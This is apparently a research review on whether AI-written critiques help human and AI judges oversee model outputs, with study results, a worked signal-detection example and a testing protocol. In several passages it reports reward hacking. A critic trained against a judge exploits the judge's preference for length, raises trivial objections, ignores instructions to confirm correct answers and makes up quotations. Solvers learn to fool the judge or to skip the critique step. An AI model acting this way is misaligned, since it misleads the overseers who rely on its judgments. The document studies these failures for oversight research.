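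The method's main weakness is that the same model writes both the critique and the correction, so a good solver can ignore its own critique, solve the problem again and get full marks. Tang and colleagues adjusted their prompt and added a check to discourage this, but their results suggest that the shortcut could still raise a model's score. Four of the six models, including GPT-4o, did better when they solved the problems from scratch (58.6% for GPT-4o) than when they criticised and corrected someone else's solution.

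It would be better to have a separate model make the correction, once with the critique and once without. Saunders and colleagues did something similar by comparing one model's revisions with and without a critique. Critiques appeared to help only when the model first picked the best of several, and using the extra computation to generate more revisions without critiques may have worked just as well.

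### Judges who already trust the model

Human judges have a different problem, knowing when to disagree with the AI. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues asked people to check the accuracy of sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Different groups got different kinds of help from an AI fact-checker. On the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, unassisted people were right 69.3% of the time. Search results with quoted evidence raised this to 73.3%. None of the other eight kinds of help made a significant difference, and with nine comparisons, the p-value of 0.023 for this one is only modest support.

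When the fact-checker also showed its reasoning and verdict, people did better if the verdict was right and worse if it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled. After the same raters had more practice, quoted evidence no longer helped them, and the fullest version, with reasoning, verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than they were with no help. How much a critic helps therefore depends on how good the judge already is, and results from new raters may not hold for the same people six months later.

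Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found the same hidden drawback on a larger scale. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks such as spotting dishonest answers and unsafe plans by AI agents. In one condition, people saw three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet, each with a short rationale. In another, Gemini split the question into smaller ones and filled in its high-confidence answers. The majority answer of three people was right 62.5% of the time without help, 61.7% with Sonnet's help and 64.5% with Gemini's.

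These small changes hide larger ones. On questions that Sonnet got wrong when it answered alone, human accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with its help, and the figures for Gemini were similar. Accuracy rose on the questions the models got right, where the increase mattered less. People also recognised fewer unsafe plans with help (81% and 85%) than without (90%). Shi and colleagues describe these as observational comparisons, so the help may not explain all of the difference. Their assistants also suggested answers, whereas a critic that attacks an answer might instead push judges towards rejecting good work.

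*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested something closer to a critique. In one experiment, 192 people were told that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and then discussed difficult questions with it. Half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made no difference overall but improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong. In a second experiment, people searched the web to check GPT-4's answers and became more confident in them, even the false ones.

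GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions in the first experiment correctly, so a judge who always agreed with it would also score 75%. An assisted judge who can't beat that score adds nothing. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an encouraging earlier experiment and concluded that some of its success may have come from people answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest. That strategy doesn't involve judging an argument, and it stops helping once the model can answer every question the person can.

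### Two hundred outputs

In a hypothetical example, a model produces 200 outputs, 40 of them flawed. A judge reviews them first alone and then, in a separate test, with AI critiques.

| | Judge alone | Judge with critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed outputs rejected (of 40) | 20 | 30 |
| Sound outputs rejected (of 160) | 8 | 24 |
| Detection rate | 50% | 75% |
| Accuracy | 86% | 83% |
| Rejections that are correct | 71% | 56% |

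With the critiques, the judge catches 10 flaws that would otherwise be missed but makes 16 more false rejections. The critiques would therefore look like a success in a study that reports only detection and a failure in one that reports only accuracy. If a missed flaw does harm *M* and a false rejection does harm *F*, the critiques are worth using when 10*M* is greater than 16*F*, which means a missed flaw must be more than 1.6 times as harmful as a false rejection. This is surely true for software that controls a medical device. For a draft email that the model can rewrite in seconds, the two harms may be closer, and the time spent reading 200 critiques also matters.

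The break-even point depends heavily on how common flaws are. If *s* is the share of outputs that are flawed, it is

*M*/*F* = (1 − *s*) × rise in false-rejection rate / (*s* × rise in detection rate)

Here *s* is 0.2, the false-rejection rate rises from 5% to 15%, and the detection rate rises by 25 points, which gives a ratio of 1.6. If the rates stayed the same but only 2% of outputs were flawed, a missed flaw would have to do 19.6 times as much harm as a false rejection for the critic to be worth using. If half were flawed, as in RealCritic, it would have to do only 0.4 times as much. A test set full of planted errors therefore makes a critic look more worthwhile than it would be in ordinary use.

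There is a further catch in this example, because the judge could have caught more flaws simply by being stricter. A standard model from psychology, signal detection theory, separates strictness from the ability to tell good work from bad. It treats suspicion as a number that follows one bell curve for sound outputs and another, equally wide, for flawed ones. The judge rejects everything above some threshold. The distance between the two curves, in standard deviations, is

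sensitivity = *z*(detection rate) − *z*(false-rejection rate)

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. The judge's sensitivity is 1.64 alone and 1.71 with critiques, which is hardly any change. Without critiques, a judge who lowered the threshold far enough to catch 30 flaws would wrongly reject about 27 sound outputs instead of 24. Nearly everything the critiques achieved here, the developer could have had for free by telling the judge to be more suspicious.

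This can happen with AI judges. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports 4,551 judgments by language models that checked work against rules. Adding an elaborate record of how the work was done made some models confidently reject correct work, but it did not make the models miss more errors. The record shifted their threshold without affecting their sensitivity.

### Where oversight differs from peer review

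The main methods from peer review research carry over well to AI critiques. Researchers can plant errors, keep unaltered copies as controls, rate each criticism separately, and pad or reword critiques.

*Tampered ML* (2026) tested how well leading AI models judge research plans by having them compare two experimental designs that differed by a single planted flaw. The models missed many of the flaws, and favoured specific, conventional designs even when the specific or conventional feature was the flaw. Judging is harder in real oversight because there is no sound version of the same plan to compare against.

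In oversight, the judge may know less than the critic. The raters in the best peer review studies were experts in the paper's subject, and even they often disagreed about which criticisms mattered. If a critic is better than every available expert, nobody can reliably rate its criticisms. Researchers can simulate this by choosing judges who know less than the experts and having the experts settle afterwards who was right. The results are informative only if judges behave the same way when there are no experts to consult.

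An AI critic may also share blind spots with the AI whose work it reviews. AI reviewers repeat one another's criticisms more than human reviewers do. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of Sonnet and Gemini, which come from different companies, compared with 0.41 between a model's errors and people's. A model that criticises its own work has all the blind spots it had when producing it. Tang and colleagues found that five of six models became 1.8 to 5.1 points less accurate after criticising and revising their own answers.

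Using a different model as the critic may help even if it is weaker. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) reports an experiment with two years of problems from a mathematics competition. The stronger model solved 71.7% of them alone and 75.0% after reading critiques by a model that could solve only 40.0%. The gain is about two problems out of 60, so this is weak evidence.

Judges who read the same critique can also pick up the same mistakes from it. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a tiny test in which four people read the same AI critique of a paper and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people are too few to prove anything, but if sharing a critique does make judgments more alike, the judges' agreement is not independent confirmation.

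Averages are a poorer guide to oversight than to peer review. If a journal publishes a flawed paper, other scientists may still find the mistake, but an AI system may act on a flawed plan within minutes. Suppose a model's work contains 99 flaws that would each cause 1 unit of damage and one that would cause 1,000. A critic that finds only the 99 smaller flaws has a detection rate of 99%, but 91% of the potential damage remains.

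### When the critic learns from the verdicts

Journals rarely train reviewers on thousands of RQI scores, but developers can train a critic on a judge's verdicts indefinitely. The critic can then learn to exploit any weakness in the judge.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model both as a solver, which answered mathematics problems, and as a critic, which argued that the answers were wrong. A weaker model judged each answer by voting eight times on whether to accept it. The solver's reward was the share of votes that accepted the answer, and the critic's was the remaining share. The critic was therefore rewarded for persuading the judge that an answer was wrong, whether or not it was.

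In early runs, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limiting critiques to 150 words stopped this, but left less room to explain a subtle error. Even with the limit, the critic learned to raise trivial objections to the wording of problems. It almost stopped confirming correct answers, despite instructions to do so. When the researchers weakened the judge further, the critic made up quotations from the solution, and the judge often accepted them as real.

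Training with this critic still produced a better solver than training against the judge alone. At its peak, the solver got 74.7% of new problems right, compared with 72.6% with the judge alone and 77.3% when it trained on the true answers. Its accuracy also stayed near that peak, whereas the solver trained without a critic learned to fool the judge and became less accurate. Critiques that would get poor marks for honesty and depth can therefore be useful in training, because the solver has to produce work that holds up against them. They would be much less suitable for a person deciding whether to trust a particular answer.

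A better score doesn't solve the problem by itself. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) first rewarded a model for reproducing as many human criticisms as possible, and the model learned to write far too many. The paper then used a score that combines detection rate and precision, but after long training the model raised this score by repeating identical criticisms. Kenton and colleagues instead rewarded the critic only when the judge reached the true verdict, using problems with known answers. The critic improved slowly, perhaps because the judge was hard to persuade or its votes were noisy.

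### When a criticism is easy to check

Many of these worries matter less if the judge can check a criticism directly. Finding the one input that crashes a program may take days, but once a critic names it, anyone can confirm the crash by running the program. The judge doesn't need to trust the critic or match its expertise. The judge can expose a made-up quotation just as easily by checking the original text.

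There is good evidence for this from AI judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual puzzles. A stronger model solved each problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model then judged whether it was correct. In three of the five pairs, adding a critic reduced the judge's wrong acceptances by 7 to 10 percentage points, with almost no increase in wrong rejections. Further rounds of argument after the first critique added little benefit.

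The critic made no difference in the other two pairs, where it was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges in these pairs also often failed to check what the critic wrote. One of them worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of the sampled correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Because both problems occurred in the same two pairs, the five pairs can't show which matters more. A developer can test for both problems before relying on a critic.

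How easily a judge can verify a criticism depends on the kind of flaw. A judge can run a counterexample, but there is no similar test for the objection that a study measured the wrong thing. In mathematics, showing that one step is wrong doesn't prove that the final answer is wrong. The hardest critique to verify is one that reports no serious problem, because the judge has to search for flaws again, which is the work the critic was supposed to save. Easy verification therefore protects the judge against false criticisms much better than against missing ones.

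### A protocol for testing a critic with a judge

The following test is for a developer who wants to know whether a particular critic helps a particular judge. Most of the steps have some evidence behind them, but nobody appears to have tried the whole sequence.

1. Collect work whose quality is known. Plant flaws in copies of sound work, including omissions and faulty reasoning, and add natural errors that came to light later. Keep unaltered copies as controls, and never show one judge both versions. Evidence: known bugs made raters more consistent in the study by McAleese and colleagues, and unaltered papers exposed false alarms in peer review tests. The advice to include natural errors is an inference.

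2. Assign judges at random to work alone or with critiques, with the same time limit. Calculate how well they would have done by always accepting the work or always adopting the critic's verdict. Evidence: Recchia and colleagues found simple deference hard to beat.

3. Ask judges how likely each piece of work is to be flawed, as well as for a verdict. Report missed flaws and false rejections separately. Evidence: Shi and colleagues found that overall accuracy can hide large changes. Using the probabilities to compare detection at equal false-rejection rates, so that strictness alone earns no credit, is an inference.

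4. Damage some critiques on purpose. Add a false criticism to critiques of sound work, and remove the decisive criticism from critiques of flawed work. Evidence: two studies show that the method is practical. The researchers behind *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* had language models spoil good critiques by making them inaccurate, incomplete or unconstructive, one fault at a time. In *EduPanel* (2026), twelve experts rated teaching videos with the help of AI scores, some of which the researchers had moved by at least two points to see who would notice. It is an inference that judges who catch such damage will also catch a critic's natural mistakes.

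5. Pad some critiques and reword others without changing their content. If the verdicts change, the judge is responding to form. Evidence: padding raised human ratings of peer reviews, rewording shifted the scores of AI judges, and Kenton and colleagues saw a critic exploit a judge's taste for length.

6. Have experts who know more than the judges rate a sample of criticisms one by one for correctness, significance and support. Evidence: Kim and colleagues used this method on reviews of scientific papers. Its value for explaining a judge's errors is an inference.

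7. Repeat the test with new material after any further training of the critic, and again once the judges have had months of practice. Evidence: Kenton and colleagues saw critics change during training, and Jain and colleagues saw help become useless or harmful as people improved. Adding a second judge that played no part in the training is an inference.

8. Before seeing any results, write down how much worse a missed flaw is than a false rejection, what share of real work is flawed, and how many missed serious flaws would rule the critic out. This step is entirely an inference, and the last number should not depend on how well the critic does on average.

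A moderately sized test can measure ordinary flaws. To have an 80% chance of detecting the changes in the invented example, a developer would need about 55 flawed and 137 sound outputs in each group, with one judgment per output. Serious flaws require a larger test, because even if the judge and critic together caught all of 100 planted serious flaws, the true miss rate could still be about 3%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 serious flaws with no misses.
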